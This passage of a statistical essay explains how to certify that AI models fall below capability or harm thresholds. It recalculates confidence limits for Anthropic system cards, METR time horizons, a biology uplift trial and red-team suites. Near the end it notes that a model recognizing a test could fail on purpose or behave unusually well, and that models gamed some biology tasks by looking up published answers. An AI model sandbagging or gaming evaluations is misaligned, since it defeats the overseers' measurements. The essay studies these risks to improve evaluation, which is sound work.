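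A planned upper limit is better than a unified interval for a decision at a fixed threshold. Both control the error rate, but the unified interval needs more trials. For its upper end to fall below 1%, a 95% unified interval needs about 310 trials with no success, 510 with one and 670 with two. The planned limit needs 299, 473 and 628 trials for the same numbers of successes. The planned limit also clears harmless models more often when a judge raises false alarms, as the example with three expected false alarms showed.

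The unified interval is better when nobody has set a threshold, or when readers want a range of plausible rates and the evaluator does not know in advance whether the result will be near zero. An evaluator can publish both if they state in the plan which one they will use to decide whether to clear the model.

### How many trials

The evaluator needs to choose the number of trials and the highest number of successes that will still count as a pass. For τ = 1% at 95% confidence, the smallest tests are 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, and 628 with at most two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of prompts needed to keep false certification under 5% at a harm rate of 1%.

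The table gives each test's chance of clearing a model, depending on the model's true rate.

| True rate | 299 trials, no success | 473 trials, at most 1 | 628 trials, at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |

All three tests are equally likely to pass a model at the threshold, but they differ in how often they pass one below it. The smallest test, with 299 trials, passes a model whose true rate is half the threshold only 22% of the time, and it fails a model at a tenth of the threshold about one time in four. It is therefore a poor choice unless the evaluator expects the true rate to be very close to zero.

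Low power also makes a pass less informative. The 5% is the chance that a model at the threshold passes, not the chance that a model that passed is at the threshold. If half of all tested models had a true rate of 1% and the other half 0.5%, then 18% of the models that passed the 299-trial test would be at 1%. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio. A clean result in n trials shifts the odds between a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀ by a factor of

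[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

299 clean trials reduce the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 4.5. Kaur calculates that a tenfold reduction takes 458 clean trials. Kaur also compares AI evaluation with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine began to require pre-registered trials with enough power to support their claims.

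*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) shows how easily the smallest test can fail. The study adds a component to small language models so they can track a long series of changes. Each trial is an input with about 43,700 changes, and the system passes only if it reads every one correctly. The aim was to show a pass rate above 99%, meaning a failure rate below 1%.

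In the initial tests, three versions of the system passed all 299 trials, which gave a lower limit of 99.003%. When the author retested one of them on a new machine, it misread one change and passed 298 of 299. That reduced the lower limit to 98.4%, below the 99% threshold, so the claim failed. The author then ran a new sample of 473 trials, a size chosen to allow one failure. The system failed one trial and met the threshold with a lower limit of 99.001%.

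### Why the cost rises near the threshold

To show that a rate is below τ, the evaluator has to distinguish it from τ. The uncertainty in the observed score shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the gap between θ and τ takes about four times as many trials. For a 95% test that clears the model 80% of the time, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.64√(τ(1 − τ)) + 0.84√(θ(1 − θ)))/(τ − θ)]².

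For a threshold of τ = 1%, showing that a model is below the threshold takes about 1,940 trials if its true rate is 0.5%, about 14,000 if it is 0.8%, and about 59,000 if it is 0.9%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the fewest trials needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5%, by number of failures observed. The table uses 90% confidence, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those above. The paper tests, in simulated environments, control policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the calculation applies to any pass/fail test.

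| Observed failures | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy with no failures needs 45 trials, while one that fails 4.4% of the time needs about fifty times as many. The trial counts in the table can be too low for planning an evaluation, though. If a policy's true failure rate is 4.4%, an evaluator who runs 2,275 trials has only about an even chance of seeing 100 failures or fewer and certifying it, and would need more trials for a higher chance.

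GS and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each policy and setting, which was not always enough to certify a policy. In a simulated driving task, their best policy failed 4.60% of the time, but they did not certify it because the upper confidence limit was 5.10%.

A low threshold τ requires many trials even for a model that never fails, because the number of clean trials needed is about 3/τ. For τ = 0.1%, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion. That paper is about ordinary programs, for which a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out failure on nearly all inputs and leave few or none to sample. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies the risk from AI agents, cites work from 1993 on how many trials it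 takes to demonstrate very small failure probabilities. For rare catastrophic behaviour, an evaluator will probably need evidence beyond a count of clean trials.

### Moving the threshold

The guarantee applies to the threshold the evaluator chose before the test. If a model succeeds once in 299 trials, the upper limit on its success rate is 1.6%, so the test does not show that the rate is below 1%. The model would pass if the developer then raised the threshold to 2%.

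"Below 2%" is still a valid statistical claim if the evaluator would have reported an upper limit whatever the result. That limit is below the true rate at most 5% of the time, and claiming a higher number makes an error even less likely. But relaxing the threshold removes the protection that the original threshold was supposed to provide. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has at most one success in 299 trials 20% of the time, so a developer who relaxes the threshold to 2% when necessary would clear such a model four times as often as the promised 5%.

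An evaluator can publish the upper confidence limit and let others apply their own thresholds. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this for its equivalence test by reporting the smallest margin at which the data support equivalence, rather than picking a margin.

When a decision depends on the result, it is better to write a plan beforehand. The plan should state the threshold, the confidence level, the number of trials, the number of successes allowed and what counts as a success. It should also fix the prompts, tools and number of tokens, because changing any of these changes the true score. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* hashed the random seeds for its sample of 473 before the machine for the test existed, and published the hash. This makes it hard to choose favourable trials later.

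### Adding trials until the claim succeeds

An evaluator whose model succeeds once in 299 trials might continue to 473 and test again, and then to 628. Each test is valid if it is the only one planned, but a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass at least one of the three in 9.3% of cases: 5.0% at 299 trials, another 2.6% at 473 and another 1.8% at 628. With no limit on the number of tests, such a model would eventually pass with certainty.

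The running upper limit falls slowly during a series of failures and jumps after each success, as plots by Nazeri and colleagues show. An evaluator who can stop at any time can therefore wait until a long run of failures brings the limit below the threshold.

At the end of their paper, GS and colleagues propose saving effort by increasing the number of trials only when early results indicate that certification is still feasible. But their Clopper–Pearson limit requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. If an evaluator checked at 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials and certified a policy with at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures respectively, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 20% of the time, twice the stated rate. Stopping early to reject a policy does not cause this problem, because it can only reduce the number of passes.

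Starting again with a new sample has a similar effect. A system with a 1% failure rate would have a 9.7% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests, one of 299 trials and one of 473. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* reports the failed repeat and the later success separately, so readers can take both into account. Combining the two results gives 2 failures in 772 trials and an upper limit of about 0.8%, which appears to support the claim, although the combined test was not planned and the samples may have come from different machines.

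A confidence sequence allows the evaluator to check after every trial. It uses the same bet as the betting limits for partial-credit scores. The gambler starts with W₀ = 1 unit of money, and after attempt t has

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · [1 − λ(xₜ − τ)],

where xₜ is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. The stake λ has to be between 0 and 1/(1 − τ), so that the gambler never goes into debt, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing xₜ.

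If θ is at or above τ, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ending a test of fixed length with 20 units or more. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville extends this 5% limit to the chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the test lasts. The evaluator can therefore stop and report "below τ" as soon as W reaches 20. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses this formula to decide when a language model may act without supervision, and *CELEUS* (2026) applies the general rule, with 1/α in place of 20, to evaluating language models.

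The stake determines how many trials the evaluator needs. The next table gives the first trial at which the evaluator could report "below 1%".

| Successes so far | Fixed number of trials | Maximum stake | λ = 10/11 | Half the maximum stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 332 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | never | 587 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | never | 842 | 872 |

With the maximum stake, a single success reduces W to zero and ends the test. A stake of 10/11 requires 33 more trials if there are no successes, but it lets the evaluator continue after a success. With this stake, W is the probability of the results at a true rate of 0.1% divided by their probability at 1%, so the procedure is a version of the sequential test that Wald developed in the 1940s.

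A model with a true rate of 0.1% would be certain to pass this test eventually, after about 445 trials on average. A model at 0.5% would have about an even chance of ever passing, because the stake is too high for that rate and a few successes can use up the gambler's money. An evaluator who is unsure about the true rate can adjust λ as results come in.

To get a running upper limit, the evaluator tracks a separate bet for every possible threshold and reports the lowest threshold for which W has reached 20. With at least 95% probability, this limit never falls below the true rate during the test. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) constructs a lower limit this way and updates it after each observation. One counterexample sets this lower limit to zero, as the maximum stake would.

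The method also lets an auditor use earlier results to choose what to test next, and stop at any time, as in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). But the procedure in that paper tests whether failure modes exist, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. Trials that an auditor selects because they look likely to fail do not estimate the same true score as trials drawn at random.

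If the evaluator only needs a few checks, dividing the allowed error among them is simpler. With three checks, each could use an error rate of 1.67%, so 408 clean trials would be enough at the first check.

### Several tests

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten kinds of attack, and its true success rate is exactly 1% on each. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them wrongly shows a rate below 1%. An evaluator who reports only the best result would make a false claim far more often than 5% of the time. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns about the same effect in clinical trials that measure several outcomes.

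The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Dobson and Murphy (2022), in *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, give the example of five tests at 1% each for an overall error rate of 5%. For a threshold of 1%, each of the five tests would need 459 clean trials, compared with 299 for a single test at 5%. With ten tests, each would need 528. The number of clean trials per test rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

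GS and colleagues use this correction because they test each policy under nine combinations of disturbances to its sensors and movements, and report those in which it is safe. Without the correction, the driving policy that failed 4.60% of the time would have passed, with an upper limit of about 4.9%. The correction covers nine combinations for a single policy, so a buyer who compared four policies and chose whichever one passed would need to correct for 36 tests.

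Testing in a fixed order avoids the correction. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses this method to choose how confident a fast AI system must be to answer without a slower check. It tests possible cut-offs from strictest to loosest, each at the full error rate, and stops at the first failure. It makes a false claim only if the first unsafe cut-off it reaches passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. An evaluator could similarly test a model with increasing token budgets and stop at the first budget for which the "below" claim fails. However, one unlucky failure early in the order prevents all the later claims.

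No correction for multiple tests is needed when the model has to pass every test. Suppose the claim is that the model is below 1% on all ten kinds of attack, and each kind is tested at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the model is at or above 1% on at least one kind. It can be cleared only by passing the test for that kind, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however closely the ten results are related.

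Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger and Hsu, in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, apply it to generic drugs, which must be shown to be practically equivalent to the original. The body must absorb neither much more nor much less of the generic than of the original, so the generic has to pass two one-sided tests, each of which can use the full 5% error rate. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger distinguishes this from a union–intersection test, where passing any one of several tests is enough, so each test needs a smaller error rate. The FDA likewise wrote in its 2017 draft guidance that requiring a drug to succeed on every main outcome does not inflate the error rate.

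Whether the evaluator needs to correct for multiple comparisons therefore depends on the claim. "Below 1% on all ten kinds of attack" needs no correction, but "below 1% on these seven of the ten" does, because the evaluator chose the seven after seeing the results.

Requiring every test to pass makes it harder to clear a safe model. With 299 trials per test, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% passes each test 74% of the time but passes all ten independent tests only 5% of the time. With 628 trials per test and up to two successes allowed, it passes all ten 77% of the time. An evaluator who plans to make a claim about many kinds of attack should therefore choose the number of trials based on the chance that a safe model passes every test.

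## How published AI evaluations report results near a limit

An evaluator can claim at a stated confidence level that a model is below a threshold only if the upper confidence limit is below it. Published evaluations rarely provide such a limit. Many compare the score itself with the threshold, and others give an interval but set no threshold. When a few well-known results are recalculated with their intervals, some of the published conclusions still hold and others become doubtful.

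### Scores against thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more capable models and sorts those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests meant to show whether either model needed level 3 or 4 (ASL-3 or ASL-4). Most were "rule-out" evaluations, which try to show that a model is below a capability threshold. A few were "rule-in" evaluations, which try to show that it has crossed one.

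In the rule-out evaluations with numerical thresholds, Anthropic compared the score with the threshold and gave no confidence limit. The last column of the table gives the one-sided 95% limit calculated from the published counts.

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 4's result | Threshold | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems, average of ten runs | 16.6 of 42 (39.5%) | 50% | at most about 53% |
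| Writing code to remove near-duplicate lines | 15 of 46 trials (32.6%) | 20% | at least 21% |
| Questions on biological weapons, answered as well as experts | 17 of 33 (51.5%) | 80% | at most 67% |
| Researchers who think it could replace a junior colleague | 0 of 4 | half | at most 53% |

The weapons questions support Anthropic's conclusion, since even the upper limit is well below 80%. The result on the programming problems is less clear. The upper limit of 53% treats the 42 problems as a random sample of similar problems and assumes the worst case, in which the model nearly always solves a given problem or nearly always fails it. For these 42 problems alone, the 420 attempts give an upper limit of about 44%. NIST calls accuracy on similar problems generalized accuracy and accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. Anthropic's threshold concerns generalized accuracy, because it stood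 for the ability to do most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. The results for each problem would show where the limit for generalized accuracy falls between 44% and 53%, but the card gives only the average.

Anthropic's rule referred to the survey participants themselves, so a result of 0 out of 4 met that part of the rule. Four answers are slightly too few to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that less than half of all Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job. If half of them thought so, four chosen at random would all disagree 6.25% of the time.

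Sonnet 4 succeeded at removing near-duplicates in 8 of 29 trials (27.6%). The one-sided limits are 14% and 44%, so the result is undecided under the three-way rule. Anthropic counted both models as over the threshold and stopped using the test to rule anything out. This was right for both, because a rule-out needs evidence that the model is below the threshold, and neither result provides it.

For two long virology tasks, Anthropic set two thresholds. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. The middle zone resembles the "undecided" result of the three-way rule, but its width is fixed regardless of the number of trials. The scores also came from the best of five attempts, so they would tend to rise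 if Anthropic allowed ten.

### The uplift trial

In the same card, Anthropic reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25% ± 13% for the group with only the internet, 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% for the group with Sonnet 4. Anthropic divided each assisted group's score by the internet-only group's score, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times and significantly higher at 5 times or more.

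Opus 4's score was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3 and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. It ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. An upper confidence limit would have supported the decision on Opus 4, but whether it supports the decision on Sonnet 4 depends on what "±" means, which Anthropic does not explain. The table gives approximate one-sided 95% upper limits on the uplift under three readings of "±", assuming nine people in each group.

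| If "±" is | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation between participants | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| a 95% margin of error for the average | 4.0 times | 2.8 times |
| the standard error of the average | 6.4 times | 4.4 times |

Opus 4's limit is above 2.8 under every reading. Sonnet 4's limit is clearly below 2.8 under the first reading, just below it under the second (2.77), and far above it under the third.

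The upper threshold has a different problem because scores cannot exceed 100%. If people without the model score 25%, the largest possible uplift is 4 times, even if the model enables everyone to write a perfect plan. An uplift of 5 times is possible only if the unassisted score is 20% or lower.

### From thresholds to overall judgement

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

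Some conclusions now compare a new model with an older one instead of with a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes the same approach in the card for that later model. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos, and so concluded that Opus 5 had not passed any threshold that Mythos had not passed.

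"About as capable" is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a small upper limit on the difference between the models. Otherwise, each model in a series could improve on the last by an amount too small to detect, until one crossed a threshold that none had appeared to approach. In 2025, Anthropic declined to treat a set of creative biology questions as a strong rule-out, partly because gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold.

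Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy evaluations are "fully saturated", which leaves Anthropic to go "on vibes". A better confidence interval would not help, because a saturated test has reached the limit of what it can measure. Some judgement is unavoidable until harder tests exist.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. More uncertainty should raise an estimate of the worst plausible case, just as a wider confidence interval has a higher upper limit. Unlike a confidence limit, though, the change from "very low" to "low" has no known error rate, and readers can't recalculate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats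 with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people at the company argued both for and against raising the risk level.

### "At least 16 hours"

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes t hours:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

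Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The interval extends down to 8.5 hours, little more than half the value that the phrase makes sound like a lower limit. This lower end is the 97.5% lower limit. If the point estimate was about 16 hours and the error on the low side is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the one-sided 95% lower limit would be about 9.4 hours. A developer with a threshold of 8 hours could therefore report that the model is above it. With a threshold of 16 hours, the interval doesn't establish whether the model is above it, although the phrase suggests that it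 is.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours seems to be a limit on what those tasks can measure. The confidence interval's upper end of 55 hours depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because few tasks are long enough to test that shape.

By a rough calculation, METR would need about 25 independent 16-hour tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours from one with a 50% horizon of 55 hours at 95% confidence. This assumes that each model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which fixes β at 0.86. The first model would then complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and the second would complete 74%.

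In June 2026, METR gave three different readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. An interval around any one of them describes sampling error under that reading but not the uncertainty about which reading is right, so anyone comparing the model with a threshold has to check all three.

### A biology trial in which few people succeeded

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use language models and the internet; the other half had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with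 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points. Both rates are close to zero, where the ordinary formula for a difference is unreliable, but Newcombe's method builds an interval from the Wilson intervals of the two groups. Let p₁ be the observed rate with models, with a Wilson interval from l₁ to u₁, and let p₂, l₂ and u₂ be the same quantities without them. The ends of the interval for the difference are

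p₁ − p₂ − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and p₁ − p₂ + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The Wilson intervals are 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. Combining them gives a 95% interval for the uplift of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes an uplift of 10 points but not one of 5. An evaluator who had planned a one-sided 95% upper limit would get +5.4 points, which still doesn't exclude 5.

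When scores are near zero, the conclusion also depends on whether the threshold is a difference or a ratio. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two completion rates, which excludes a threefold increase but not a doubling. It would also exclude the 2.8-fold increase that Anthropic used for its planning trial, although that trial compared average scores on written plans rather than completion rates in a laboratory.

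Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. The paper's p-value of 0.759 comes from a test of whether models increased completion, so it doesn't show that any increase is small. The confidence interval supports the conclusion for the core sequence if "substantially" means by 7 percentage points or more. If completion rates were 6% and models had no effect, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding an increase of 5 percentage points.

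Results from the easier tasks are consistent with a much larger effect. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Newcombe's interval for that difference runs from −1.8 to +28 points, so it includes both no effect and a large one. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Few people in either group finished the whole sequence, so the main outcome provided little information about how much models helped with the intermediate steps.

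After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model adds useful information because it includes the tasks that more people completed. But they chose it after seeing the low completion rates, and the interval depends on how similar they assumed the tasks to be.

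### Red-team suites with no harmful outputs

Red-team evaluations try to provoke harmful outputs. In July 2026, Kaur calculated the upper limit on a model's rate of harmful outputs if it produced none on a test suite, for eight widely used suites. The one-sided 95% upper limit would be 0.57% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 0.14% for the largest suite, which has 2,100 items. These limits are based on the sizes of the suites, not on actual model results. The largest suite consists of multiple-choice questions, so it tests what a model knows about safety more than whether an attacker can make it cause harm.

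A clean result on suites of this size is informative about common harms but much less so about rare ones, because Kaur's probabilities show that a clean result is likely even if the model sometimes produces rare harms.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
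| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur goes further and argues that for sufficiently rare harms no feasible test suite could be informative. Suppose a harm rate of p is unacceptable and p/2 is acceptable. Halving the odds that the rate is p rather than p/2 takes about 1.39/p prompts with no harm observed. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, no test can halve the odds when p is below about 1 in 70,000.

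The boundary depends on these choices. If the only acceptable rate were zero, half as many prompts would be enough. But the number of prompts needed still grows in proportion to 1/p, so there would be a boundary somewhere under other choices too. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger suites and rely on other evidence for harms that would be catastrophic at a rate of one in a million.

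How to interpret a single failure also depends on which rates are being compared. Exactly one harmful output in 520 prompts is nearly 7 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. But the same result favours the higher rate when the comparison is between 0.1% and 0.05%, because it is about 1.5 times as likely at 0.1%.

All of this assumes that the prompts are nearly independent. In practice, many prompts share a template or paraphrase one another, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives the example of groups of 25 related prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a group. Under the common shortcut, 520 such prompts count as about 153 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 0.57% to 1.9%. The beta distribution from the hierarchical models discussed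 earlier gives about 1.2% for the same correlation. For a claim about prompts in general, 0.57% would therefore be too low by a factor of more than three on the first calculation and about two on the second.

Some reports leave it unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from these counts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced one to five such responses, the observed rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. This is the rate that matters for release, because users receive individual responses.

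In a preliminary review of nine public reports from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials. None of the reports described how the trials were related. The reports don't give readers enough information to calculate a valid interval for the other results.

### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts for the random error from sampling tasks and answers. More trials reduce this sampling error, but they don't reduce the error from a test that measures the wrong quantity, which can be much larger than the interval when there are thousands of trials.

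Poor prompts or tools can cause a test to bring out only a share s of the successes that a determined user would get. If the model's real success rate is θ, the test then estimates sθ, and an upper limit of U on that rate becomes an upper limit of U/s on θ. For example, U is 1% after 299 failures and no successes. If the test brings out half of the possible successes, the upper limit on the real success rate is 2%.

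Prompts and settings probably affected one comparison in Anthropic's 2025 card. On a suite of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that this might be partly because it had optimized the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. The definition of success also affects scores. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, but taking its best answer from 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what attackers can do, which the ± 0.08 does not measure.

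A model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose or behave unusually well. As Kaur notes, all its answers would then follow from a single strategy, so 520 refusals might reflect one decision to refuse during tests. Treating them as 520 independent trials would make the upper limit far too low, and running more of the same prompts would not correct the error.

The test tasks may also differ from those the model is given in use. Kaur compared the wording of two popular red-team suites with that of 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the suites had an average similarity of about 0.18, while the similarity between the suites and the real queries was about 0.06. The real queries mostly came from ordinary use, so this comparison can't show whether the suites resemble actual attacks. Still, a limit computed from the test bounds the harm rate under attack only if the evaluator can connect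 the test prompts to the attacks expected in practice.

Scoring errors can make a result too high or too low. In some computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that its models could score highly by looking up published answers, which would make them seem more capable of new work than they were. It also considered the expert grading of the weapons questions unreliable, so the upper limit of 67% calculated from those grades is less reliable than it looks. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes a customer-service benchmark with wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong, which made it appear overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, nearly all agents' estimates of their own success appeared more accurate.

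### Safety margins and other replies

Evaluators know about these errors and often respond by setting the test's threshold below the level that would be dangerous. For its suite of research tasks, Anthropic committed in advance to a threshold of 0.6, which it described as conservative. Opus 4 scored 0.355, which is 0.245 below the threshold. If Opus 4 was really at least as good as Sonnet 3.7 at these tasks, weak prompting lowered its score by at least 0.085. The margin is almost three times that size, but nobody measured the actual error, and it could be larger.

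Anthropic also tries to reduce the errors themselves. It tests versions of its models without safety training so that refusals don't hide the models' capabilities, refines prompts after studying failures, and gives its decision-makers the highest score that any version reached during training. Using the highest score makes a model look more capable than its average version, which is the safer way to err when ruling out a capability. But it also makes the confidence level hard to state, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck.

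A positive control would give the margin a firmer basis. Kaur recommends testing a model known to have the capability and recording how often the procedure reveals it. If the procedure succeeds in ten out of ten such tests, the one-sided 97.5% lower limit on s is 69%. To show that θ is below 1%, the evaluator would then need a 97.5% upper limit on sθ below 0.69%, which takes 532 clean trials instead of 299. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the final claim is wrong at most 5% of the time.

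A margin works only if the procedure reveals the capability as well in the new model as in the control. That assumption would fail if the new model recognized tests, and the calculation would not show the failure. A margin is therefore a good way to correct for weak prompting that the evaluator can measure, but not for deliberate deception.

### What NIST asks evaluators to report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and asked for comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for people who run benchmark tests on language models and AI agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

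The draft's section on reporting is the most relevant to results near a limit. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it calls for confidence intervals or standard errors with the results. In passages quoted by the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft distinguishes variation between a model's answers from variation between test items, and warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or test conditions. The quoted passages also advise evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, describe releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and call for evaluators to state the qualifications on their claims.

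The Princeton group supports these practices and also recommends running each task several times, varying the prompts, and reporting the worst outcomes along with the average. In its study of 14 models, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. Varying the prompts seems especially valuable for a safety claim because it lets the evaluator measure some of the error that the interval would otherwise leave out.

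Kaur proposes a stricter template for clean red-team results, in which evaluators report the exact counts, what counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts, an upper limit, and the result of a positive control. A hundred attempts by one expert to break a model, each informed by the last, count as one trial under this template. Evaluators already have most of these items and can publish them without extra work. The exception is the positive control, which requires further testing and a model known to be dangerous.
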